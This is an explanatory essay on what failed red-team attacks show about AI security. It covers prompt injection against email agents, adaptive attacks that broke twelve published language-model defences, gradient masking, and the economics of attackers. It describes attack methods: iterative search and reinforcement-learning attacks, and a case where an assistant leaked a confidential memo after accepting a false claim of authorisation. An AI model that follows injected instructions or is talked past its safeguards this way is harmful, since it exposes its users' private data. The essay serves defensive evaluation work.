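# When an attack fails in realistic conditions, should defenders relax?

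## What a failed attack shows and what it leaves open

Organisations that build or deploy AI systems use red teams, which are people or programs that attack the systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Many of these attacks fail, especially when the red team works under the same limits as an outside attacker. Researchers disagree about how much these failures should reassure defenders, because attackers can switch to methods that the test did not cover.

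In an invented example, a company is about to release an email agent, a program built on a language model that reads a user's inbox, summarises it and sends replies. The red team tests it with 300 known prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in content an AI agent reads to make the agent act for the attacker. Each injection arrives in an ordinary email and tries to make the agent forward private messages to a stranger. None of them works. Real tests have come close to this result. *NetInjectBench* (2026) reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios against an agent for running computer networks, once a policy check was added between the model and its tools.

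Such a test is usually summarised by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacker goals reached, which here is 0%. ASR@N is the share reached within N attempts per goal, so the team would report ASR@10 if it had allowed ten attempts at each. The 300 emails form a static attack suite, meaning that the team chose the attacks before the test and did not change them in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces. In *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents that handle email, banking and travel, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called static suites unsatisfactory for judging robustness to prompt injection, because existing prompt injections were mostly generic and took no account of the model under attack, and because, for any specific attack, it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops it.

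The same difficulty comes up with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. It comes up especially with universal jailbreaks, which work across most requests in a domain. It came up earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to make a machine-learning model make errors.

Views differ on whether the company should now worry less. Some researchers say it should not relax at all, since a capable attacker will redesign the attack around whatever stopped the 300. Others say a failure under realistic conditions is good news because most real attackers have a small attacker budget, meaning the queries, money, computing power, time and skill they can use. Conditions are realistic here if the test is run against the complete system and limits the attacker to the access, knowledge and spending expected in deployment. A third view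 is that the company should estimate the cost to break, which is the expected spending needed to find one working attack on the defence, and stop worrying only about attackers for whom a success is worth less than that.

### How tests differ

An attack success rate of zero means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a tester has to specify. Its benchmark covers ten open-source agent applications, including a real email agent called Inbox Zero. Each of its 46 scenarios fixes the application's starting state, the security policy, the exact violation the attacker wants, the attacker's role and permitted operations, and an automatic check of whether the violation took place. Changing any of these can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

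Tests differ most in how much the attacker is allowed to know. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. It is probably the closest published counterpart to the example here. The organisers told contestants how each defence worked and how the assistant retrieved emails. They withheld the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the exact markers that set untrusted text apart, and the names of the assistant's tools. Contestants could not read the assistant's replies, but they learned after every submission which steps had succeeded, and there was no penalty for failed attempts. Someone who emails a stranger's agent would rarely get that kind of feedback, so in this respect the contest tested the defences harder than ordinary deployment would.

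The number of attempts matters even within a single conversation. In one *GreyZone* case study, an automated red-teaming tool tried to get a company assistant to reveal a confidential memo. The assistant refused at first, accepted a false claim of authorisation in the fourth message and disclosed the protected figures in the fifth. A tester who stopped after one message would have recorded a failed attack. But more messages do not always help. The same tool used all ten messages it was allowed against a coding agent and did not extract a credential.

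Attack goals also differ in difficulty. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections rarely succeeded when the attacker wanted something obviously sensitive, such as an authentication code sent by email. A test suite of such goals will have a lower ASR than one where the attacker only wants the agent to send a bland message, and an ASR pooled across both kinds of goal hides this difference.

Whether an attack fails can also depend on whether the team attacked a language model directly through its programming interface (API) or a finished product, with its filters, permissions and extra instructions. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) planted instructions in web pages to try to make OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reveal a dummy secret. Some wordings worked every time through the API, but wordings from the same set failed in all 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product. Rahman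 and Kim could not see inside the product, and they list at least five possible reasons for the difference, including a different underlying model and a filter on web content. The product result is the relevant one for ChatGPT users. A company that builds its own agent on the API can't rely on that result, because whatever stopped the attacks may be missing from its own system.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

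Cryptographers design cipher systems on the assumption that everything except the key is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces this rule to an 1883 article on military ciphers by August Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it.

Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, but Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

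Petitcolas extends the principle to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. The email contest roughly followed this pattern. Its organisers published the defences and withheld, among other things, a random suffix on the tool's name, which a defender can change in a moment. The company in the example should therefore ask why the 300 attacks failed. If they failed because the attackers didn't know how its filter works, the company is relying on a secret that is hard to replace, since replacing it means building a new filter.

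Kerckhoffs's principle is in tension with testing under realistic conditions. A test that limits attackers to the knowledge they are expected to have today may describe the first month after release quite well, but the principle concerns the period after that, when attackers may have learned more about the system.

### What zero out of 300 rules out

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the "rule of three". For the email agent, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

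The rule of three is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. Published bounds for AI systems are often a little higher than the rule's, because researchers tend to use two-sided intervals. *NetInjectBench* gives an upper limit of 1.58% for its 0 out of 240, where the rule would give 1.25%.

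The 1% figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. But attackers try more than once. At 1% per attempt, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the red team would need roughly 5,800 failures in a row.

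All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and an attacker who keeps resending the same email is not making independent attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested a small open model, estimated that resending one prompt ten times succeeds less often than ten independent attempts would. On that estimate, assuming independence overstates this attacker's chances.

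The 300 injected emails may be variations on a handful of templates, which would make the test much smaller than it looks. The main comparison in *AgentDojo*, for example, used one generic wording across all 629 of its security cases. If the 300 emails came from ten templates, and whether an email works depends almost entirely on its template, then the team has run only about ten independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the share of templates that work then rises from 1% to about 26%.

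Even when calculated correctly, the upper limit on an attack's success rate covers only attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. *Learning to Inject* (2026) ran several fixed templates on the same 144 cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One template never succeeded, which gave an upper limit of 2.6%. Another succeeded in about 3.4% of cases, above that limit. Both calculations are correct, because each applies only to its own template.

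Rahman and Kim found a much wider gap. They tried ten openly worded kinds of injection on GPT-4o through the API, 20 times each, and none of the 200 trials succeeded (the interval's upper limit was 1.9%). When they reworded the same goal, the pooled success rate was 40%, and single wordings ranged from 0% to 100%. They warn that such intervals describe the wordings they chose, "not a population parameter". Repeating the identical set-up gave 32% instead of 40%, and the intervals do not cover that variation either. Thirteen new pages that they wrote by hand around other pretexts failed in all 130 trials. That result is also limited to what two people thought of and does not cover what an automated search might find.

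Running the same 300 emails another thousand times would narrow the interval but would not show how the defence handles other emails. There is no list of every email an attacker might write, so a red team cannot draw a random sample from one. The team can, however, look for attacks in more ways, for instance by hiring people who try to beat this particular defence.

### Three claims that run together

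Reports of failed attacks tend to mix up three claims: that this attack failed, that this kind of attack fails, and that this system is safe. These claims require very different evidence.

Even though "this attack failed" describes something that already happened, the claim needs checking. Zhou and colleagues say that a negative result in their benchmark means the red-teaming service did not demonstrate the specified attack "under the tested conditions", not that the agent is secure. They log delivery failures and timeouts separately, because an attack that never arrived is no evidence of resistance. In the main phase of the email contest, about 9,000 of 371,000 submissions never reached the model because the assistant did not retrieve them. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, some near-zero rates came with malformed outputs whose cause nobody had investigated, and the paper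 warns against interpreting those rates as robustness. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, whenever a study reports zero harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Saying "this kind of attack fails" generalises from the attacks tested to all similar ones, and published results on prompt injection give little support for doing that. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from templates, about the size of the suite in the example. On such benchmarks, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was below 5%. It rose to 32% when the organisers replayed human-written attacks from their contest. The rate for GPT-5 rose from at most 0.2% to about 23%. The replay counted any unauthorised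 tool use as a success, so these figures are for models, not for complete products with detectors around them.

The same contest also produced stronger evidence. In its second phase, contestants who knew what the defences were spent five weeks attacking an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini that had every defence switched on, and no submission succeeded. This result supports a general claim far better than 300 old emails do, though only for one model and one narrow goal, getting the assistant to send a particular email.

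Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can declare something insecure after watching it fail, but no observation allows them to declare it secure. A system with no known weakness may have none, or it may have one that nobody has found yet.

Herley also argues that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute the claim that it is insecure. This is a problem for defenders who would never relax. If they accept every such claim, they can only add precautions, never drop one, and they have no way to rank the ones they have. Herley's example is a six-letter lowercase password that he had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not disprove a warning that someone will guess it. The warning becomes testable once it specifies a period. The company's claim about its email agent becomes testable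 if it specifies both a period and an attacker, for example, that over the next year nobody who knows the design and has 100 attempts will get this agent to forward private mail. A single success would prove that wrong.

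## The case against relaxing, from attacks redesigned for each defence

The researchers who argue most firmly against relaxing have spent about a decade breaking published defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) start from an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that prevents it but is still not robust. For example, a filter that deletes any email matching one of the red team's 300 texts would reduce the attack's success rate on the company's test to 0%, but would let a 301st text through.

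Real filters are rarely that crude, but milder forms of the same problem occur. A defender who tunes a prompt, a detector or a model's training until the known attacks fail has selected for whatever stops those attacks. The attacker then sees the result and chooses another attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They would call a defence strong only if it also withstands future attacks within its threat model. On this view, the company's 0 out of 300 is a sanity check, and Tramèr and colleagues would want researchers to move such results to an appendix.

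The company can't decide how worried to be from logic alone, because a better attack might exist but be extremely hard to find. The argument is persuasive mainly because researchers who looked for a better attack nearly always found one, and by 2020 they were mostly using existing tools.

### Detectors that failed once the attacker knew about them

By 2017, many researchers working on image classifiers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to merely detecting them. The first seven papers to propose such detectors contained ten schemes, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

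One defence retrained the classifier with an extra category for altered images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered images when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly against the retrained network, and it succeeded every time, with about 10% more distortion in the image.

Another scheme ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. On a set of small colour photographs, it caught 95% of attacks that had not been adapted to it. When Carlini and Wagner first adapted an attack to it, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that their measure of progress was badly scaled for the algorithm they were using, and replaced it with one that averaged over many fixed copies of the network. The new attack succeeded 98%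 of the time. If they had stopped after the first try, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They called this the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, since evading it took about five times as much distortion on the photographs, although people still could not see the changes.

### Gradient masking step by step

Attacks on image classifiers can fail even when the classifier is no safer. Athalye and colleagues found a common reason for this, which depends on how the usual attack searches.

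The attacker starts with an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y, and a loss function L, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of L gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in that direction, trims the result so that no pixel strays beyond an agreed limit, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

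xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here α is the size of the step and Proj does the trimming.

Suppose the defender rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6. If the attacker nudges it to 0.63, it still becomes 0.6, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Where the rounded value jumps, such as at 0.65, the gradient is undefined. The attack therefore has no direction to move in and stays where it started, and the tester records the classifier as robust. This is called gradient masking. The defence removes the gradient that guides the attack, but the classifier makes the same mistakes as before, and an attacker who knew which pixels to push from 0.62 to 0.66 could still fool it.

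Athalye and colleagues restored the signal with a differentiable stand-in. Write g for the rounding and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f at the point g(x), multiplied by the gradient of g. The gradient of g is zero or undefined, which is why the attack stalls. But rounding changes an image only slightly, since otherwise the classifier would stop working on ordinary pictures. So g(x) ≈ x, and the gradient of x with respect to itself is 1. Putting 1 in place of the useless factor gives, for the attacker's current image x̂:

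∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image forwards through the real defence, including the rounding, and uses the stand-in only when working backwards to get the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each step is slightly off, so the attack needs more of them, but together they lead to an adversarial example. The method extends to any component that the attacker can roughly imitate with a smooth function. Using the stand-in in both directions worked far less well in their tests, or not at all, presumably because the attack then targets a different system from the real one.

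Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, like a column of mercury. Its designers built a special attack for it, which left the classifier 50% accurate. An attack using the stand-in reduced accuracy to 0% at the same distortion limit. The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding made the classifier weaker.

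Attacks on randomised defences need a different change. If the defence resizes or pads each image at random, the gradient from a single run is misleading, so the attacker has to average gradients over many runs. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a broader attack of this kind as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging over the randomness reduced that to zero.

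Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that attackers without access to the model's internals do better than attackers with access, which should be impossible if the search is working properly. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. They cautioned that the signs don't cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the signs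 do miss some cases.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Designers responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences, almost all already tested this way, and circumvented every one. In most cases the defended classifier was no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one. Twelve of the thirteen design teams wrote back to confirm the results.

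One of the thirteen defences deliberately masked the classifier's gradients with a component that made its output jump when the input changed slightly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from 20,000 small changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%.

Another defence used two checks that were meant to be hard to pass together. Altered images close to the border between two categories tend to change label when someone adds random noise, while images far from the border are suspiciously stable, so the defence rejected images that showed either sign. Its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to satisfy four conditions at once, which is very hard to optimise. In a simpler attack, Tramèr and colleagues made an image that the classifier confidently mislabelled, then moved it back towards the original by repeated halving until it passed both checks. Accuracy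 fell to zero on the small photographs, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

They blamed the designers' methods, since no new technique was needed. Many designers had reused an attack that once beat somebody else's defence, which in practice makes it a fixed attack again. In the email agent's case, if the company hires people to attack its particular filter and they fail, that evidence is only as good as the attackers' effort and skill.

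The way these critics selected defences makes it unlikely that they picked easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers on detection. Athalye and colleagues took every ICLR 2018 defence that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose for variety and reported every defence they had chosen. However, the defences were academic prototypes, and Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on them.

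Adaptive attacks showed that many defences only seemed to work, but a much smaller number held up, within limits. The two that Athalye and colleagues couldn't weaken in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, and the better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. According to a review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in tests, though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of alteration. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers, has a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for changes too small for people to notice.

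### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that, despite these lessons, the situation has become worse with language models because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

In the image work, researchers typically let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, and the attack succeeded if the model mislabelled the image. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, and success often means getting a "harmful" answer, though people disagree about what counts as harmful. Text also comes in discrete units, so gradients are a poor guide to which word to change. Rando and colleagues note that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

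Scoring adds its own errors. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool both the judge and the target, so a strong attack is counted as a failure. A designer could even build the judge into the defence and block every answer it flags as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

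Prompt injection is easy to score, because the email agent either forwarded the private message or it didn't. But a yes-or-no outcome makes it harder to search for attacks that work, because an attack that nearly worked gets the same score as one that wasn't close. Google DeepMind's researchers found this when they built attacks on their own Gemini models.

All of this makes a failed attack less informative than it used to be. Testers of image classifiers have a standard attack that needs little compute and usually finds the errors if nothing masks the gradient, but testers of language models have no equivalent. When an automated attack on a language model fails, the attack may well have been too weak. Rando and colleagues also record more hopeful views, including that layered systems which stop attacks most of the time may be secure enough in practice.

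### Twelve defences for language models

The largest test of this position on language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). The team, drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

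The defences work in four ways. Three rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted content, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the untrusted content.

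Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In all four, the attacker proposes texts, scores the system's reaction to each one, keeps the best and revises them, then repeats the process.

- Gradient attacks adapt the image method to text. The team found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. For each case the model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
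- The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and asks a language model to produce improved variants, while a second model grades how close each came. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

With the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. The search attack raised them above 95%. The success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from the 2% its designers had reported to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every request, against StruQ in every case tried, and against RPO 98% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through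 71%. Attacks that made no use of how MELON works succeeded against it 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% once the attacker knew the design.

The detailed results are more uneven than these headline figures. The table shows two of the four models that the team paired with external defences. The fixed attack is a single *AgentDojo* template, and the query counts are medians over the cases where the search succeeded.

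| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
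| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The 1% figure is omitted here because it measures two defences together, Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack template succeeded 28% of the time, so that combination would not have looked secure even before the search.

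The GPT-5 Mini results are stronger evidence against fixed attacks than the headline numbers are. The template never worked on this model, even with no defence. A company that ran only the fixed test would have recorded 0% in every row and concluded that each defence was excellent, although the test could not distinguish any of them from having no defence. The search found successful attacks in 75% of cases on the undefended model. It also suggests that Spotlighting and PIGuard help somewhat on GPT-5 Mini, cutting the rate to a little under half, which the fixed test could not show. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these figures too, but they did not test this.

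Human attackers as a group did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the group succeeded in all of them, often with hundreds of people trying each scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Most individual submissions failed, but success rates varied by model. With Spotlighting as the defence, fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini and about 44% worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contest counted a submission as successful only if the agent also finished the user's own task, a stricter standard than the one for the automated attacks. Participants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text.

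A company could run a test in which 99 out of 100 skilled attempts fail and still have a system that attackers can beat as a group. Whether it should worry more about the group or the average attacker depends on whether attackers share what works and how many want to target its users.

### Results from other teams

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped break the twelve defences, had also worked on the earlier image papers, so the results may depend partly on a small group of unusually good attackers. Other tests gave similar results, though with smaller gaps in some cases.

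The most telling example comes from Google DeepMind's tests of its own models. The company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections that try to extract private data, such as a passport number (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0, and their success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. It then used its attack methods to optimise new injections against Gemini 2.5. One method, in which an attacking model generates variations of promising wordings and discards the rest, succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving calendar events. Shi and colleagues write that without this second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

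The 18% and the 94.6% are not strictly comparable, because the replay covered five tools and three kinds of private data, whereas the 94.6% is for the single best injection in one scenario. The like-for-like comparison is with Gemini 2.0 in that same scenario, where the attack had reached 100%. In an email scenario, the same method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. An attack that appends random-looking text fell from 98.6% to 0% in the calendar scenario. The training clearly helped against some methods but barely helped against one, and an attacker would use that one. All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

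Adapting an attack to a defence sometimes made it less effective. Shi and colleagues compared adapted and unadapted versions of three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and the adapted version did worse in eight of the 24 pairings. They suspect something like gradient masking, in which the defence gave the attack's search a noisy signal, so attacks prepared on the undefended model worked better. A red team should therefore try both versions before treating a failed attack as evidence that a defence works.

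They also found a combination against which adaptive attacks usually failed. With a warning after the untrusted content telling the model not to reveal private information, the branching attack's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. A 6.2% success rate is still high if an attacker can send the same text to thousands of people.

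Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, reached similar conclusions about StruQ and about SecAlign, a forerunner of Meta SecAlign. SecAlign's designers had reported zero success for an optimised attack, but they had mostly tested one goal, making the model print a set phrase. With varied goals, the same existing method scored 0.24 and 0.72 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success. Adapting it to the defence raised the scores to 0.46 and 0.88. More than half of the increase from zero on each benchmark therefore came from testing more goals, which any company can do without a specialist. Adapting a simpler, hand-written attack to SecAlign did not make it more successful. The samples for the optimised attacks were small, at 50 and 25 cases.

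*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the twelve defences on two small open models, and again found that adapted attacks succeeded more often on average than fixed ones. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adapted one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. These increases are far smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found. They may still be too large, because to save computing time He and colleagues ran the adapted attacks on only 40 cases, selected as vulnerable, and the fixed attacks on all 420.

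He and colleagues built a defence that trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. That is a good result by current standards, but the designers tested their own defence, and thirteen teams that had done the same turned out to be wrong in 2020. The result should count for more once outsiders have tried to break the defence.

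### What follows if the attacker has ample computing power

The main objection to this argument is that the attackers in these studies had advantages that real ones often lack. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume plenty of computing power, and they aim to find out whether a defence works at all, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". When they attacked detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would seldom see.

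They defend the assumption as standard practice in security, where a test is meant to measure the defence, not the attacker's resources. They accept that some systems, such as good ciphers, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. But they don't think this applies to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues took a stricter position in 2018, writing that one defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

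That example is persuasive because both numbers are tiny, and nobody would change their plans over nine seconds. It doesn't follow that raising the price of an attack from ten dollars to a hundred thousand achieves nothing, and neither paper shows that. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't show it either, since it concerns what attackers will learn rather than what they can afford.

Nasr and colleagues showed that people can find working attacks against all twelve defences with known methods. This refutes the designers' general claim, based on fixed tests, that attacks of this kind fail. It does not show how many real attackers would make the effort. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though they broke all four they tested.

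The result also does not cover every type of defence. The team left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted content, because injected text could not change the plan and the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. He and colleagues also left them out. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. For example, an email agent that must read a message before deciding how to handle it may not be able to work this way. Still, most of the broken defences on record are models and detectors that failed to recognise an attack, so they provide less evidence about systems that restrict what a successful injection could do.

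The study also reports how many queries the attacks needed, and most of these results are bad news for defenders. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 14, and PIGuard raised it to 46. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised it from 58 to 110. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty, particularly for GPT-5 Mini. But most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Shi and colleagues estimated that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10. In many of these cases, then, attackers needed little of the computing power available to them.

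They did need feedback. With every one of those queries, the attacker learned something about how the system had reacted, and, as in the public email contest, failed attempts carried no penalty. None of these studies measured how often an outsider without such feedback would succeed.

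## The case for relaxing, from the limits on real attackers

Most criminals have to make money from breaking a defence, but researchers don't. Some security researchers think this explains why so many known weaknesses cause so little harm. On their view, the company with the email agent needs to know whether anybody would find it worthwhile to get past its filter, not whether a gifted attacker with a cluster of graphics processors could. If the usual attacks already fail against the complete product, many attackers will probably do something else.

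### Why most careless users come to no harm

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain why so few accounts are hijacked when so many people have poor password habits. One survey had found that 90% of people shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as good as its weakest point, nearly everybody should have been hacked repeatedly.

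In the weakest-point model, one defender faces one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block every attack. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that this model can't describe every user at once. The internet then had about two billion users. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third as many as there were software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users could not have a persistent attacker of their own.

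Herley also objects that if a defender must block every attack, as the model requires, then blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none. Most experts soften this requirement by adding that protection should suit the value of the asset, but Herley finds the qualification too vague for defenders to know which attacks to ignore.

### When an attack pays

Florêncio and Herley model many attackers and many defenders instead of one of each. An attacker picks a method and uses it on as many people as possible, without knowing in advance who will succumb or what they own. Attackers repeat profitable methods and copy them from each other, and they drop unprofitable ones even if those worked on some people.

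Their formula gives each user a different gain and a different chance of succumbing. A simplified version treats all targets alike:

N · p · G > F + N · c

N is the number of targets, p is the probability that attacking one of them ends in a gain, and G is the size of that gain. F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, such as writing the tools, and c is the extra cost of each target. p must account for every step needed to get the money, including the bank failing to stop the theft after the victim falls for the attack.

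In a hypothetical case where p = 0.001 and G = $200, the attacker earns an average of $0.20 per target. If each target costs $0.25 to reach, the attacker loses an average of $0.05 per target, and reaching more people increases the loss. If each target costs $0.05, the attacker makes an average of $0.15 per target and, with fixed costs of $15,000, turns a profit after reaching more than 100,000 people.

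Suppose a defence cuts p to 0.0002. Average income falls to $0.04 and even the cheaper attack loses money, although it still works on one target in 5,000. Researchers who ask only whether anyone can break a defence would count this one as broken, but it is good enough for a company worried about this kind of criminal.

However, the company's test doesn't show that p is that low. The 1% upper bound from its 300 failed attempts is fifty times higher, and at 1% the attack would earn $2 per target. When each attempt is cheap, 300 failed emails are too few to show that the attack is unprofitable.

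Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account that contains $100 and has the owner's dog's name as its password. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million customers. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same account and have to share the $100. Each attacker's average return per customer is then a hundred million times smaller than the $100 it first appeared to be.

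These percentages are invented too, and multiplying them assumes that the three traits are unrelated. People who post about their dog may well be more likely to use its name as a password, which would help the attacker. But the correlation would have to be very strong for the scheme to work.

The example also shows how careless people can benefit from careful ones. An attacker who can't tell them apart has to spend resources on all the attempts that fail. If there are enough failures, nobody runs the attack, and the people it would have worked on never learn that they were vulnerable.

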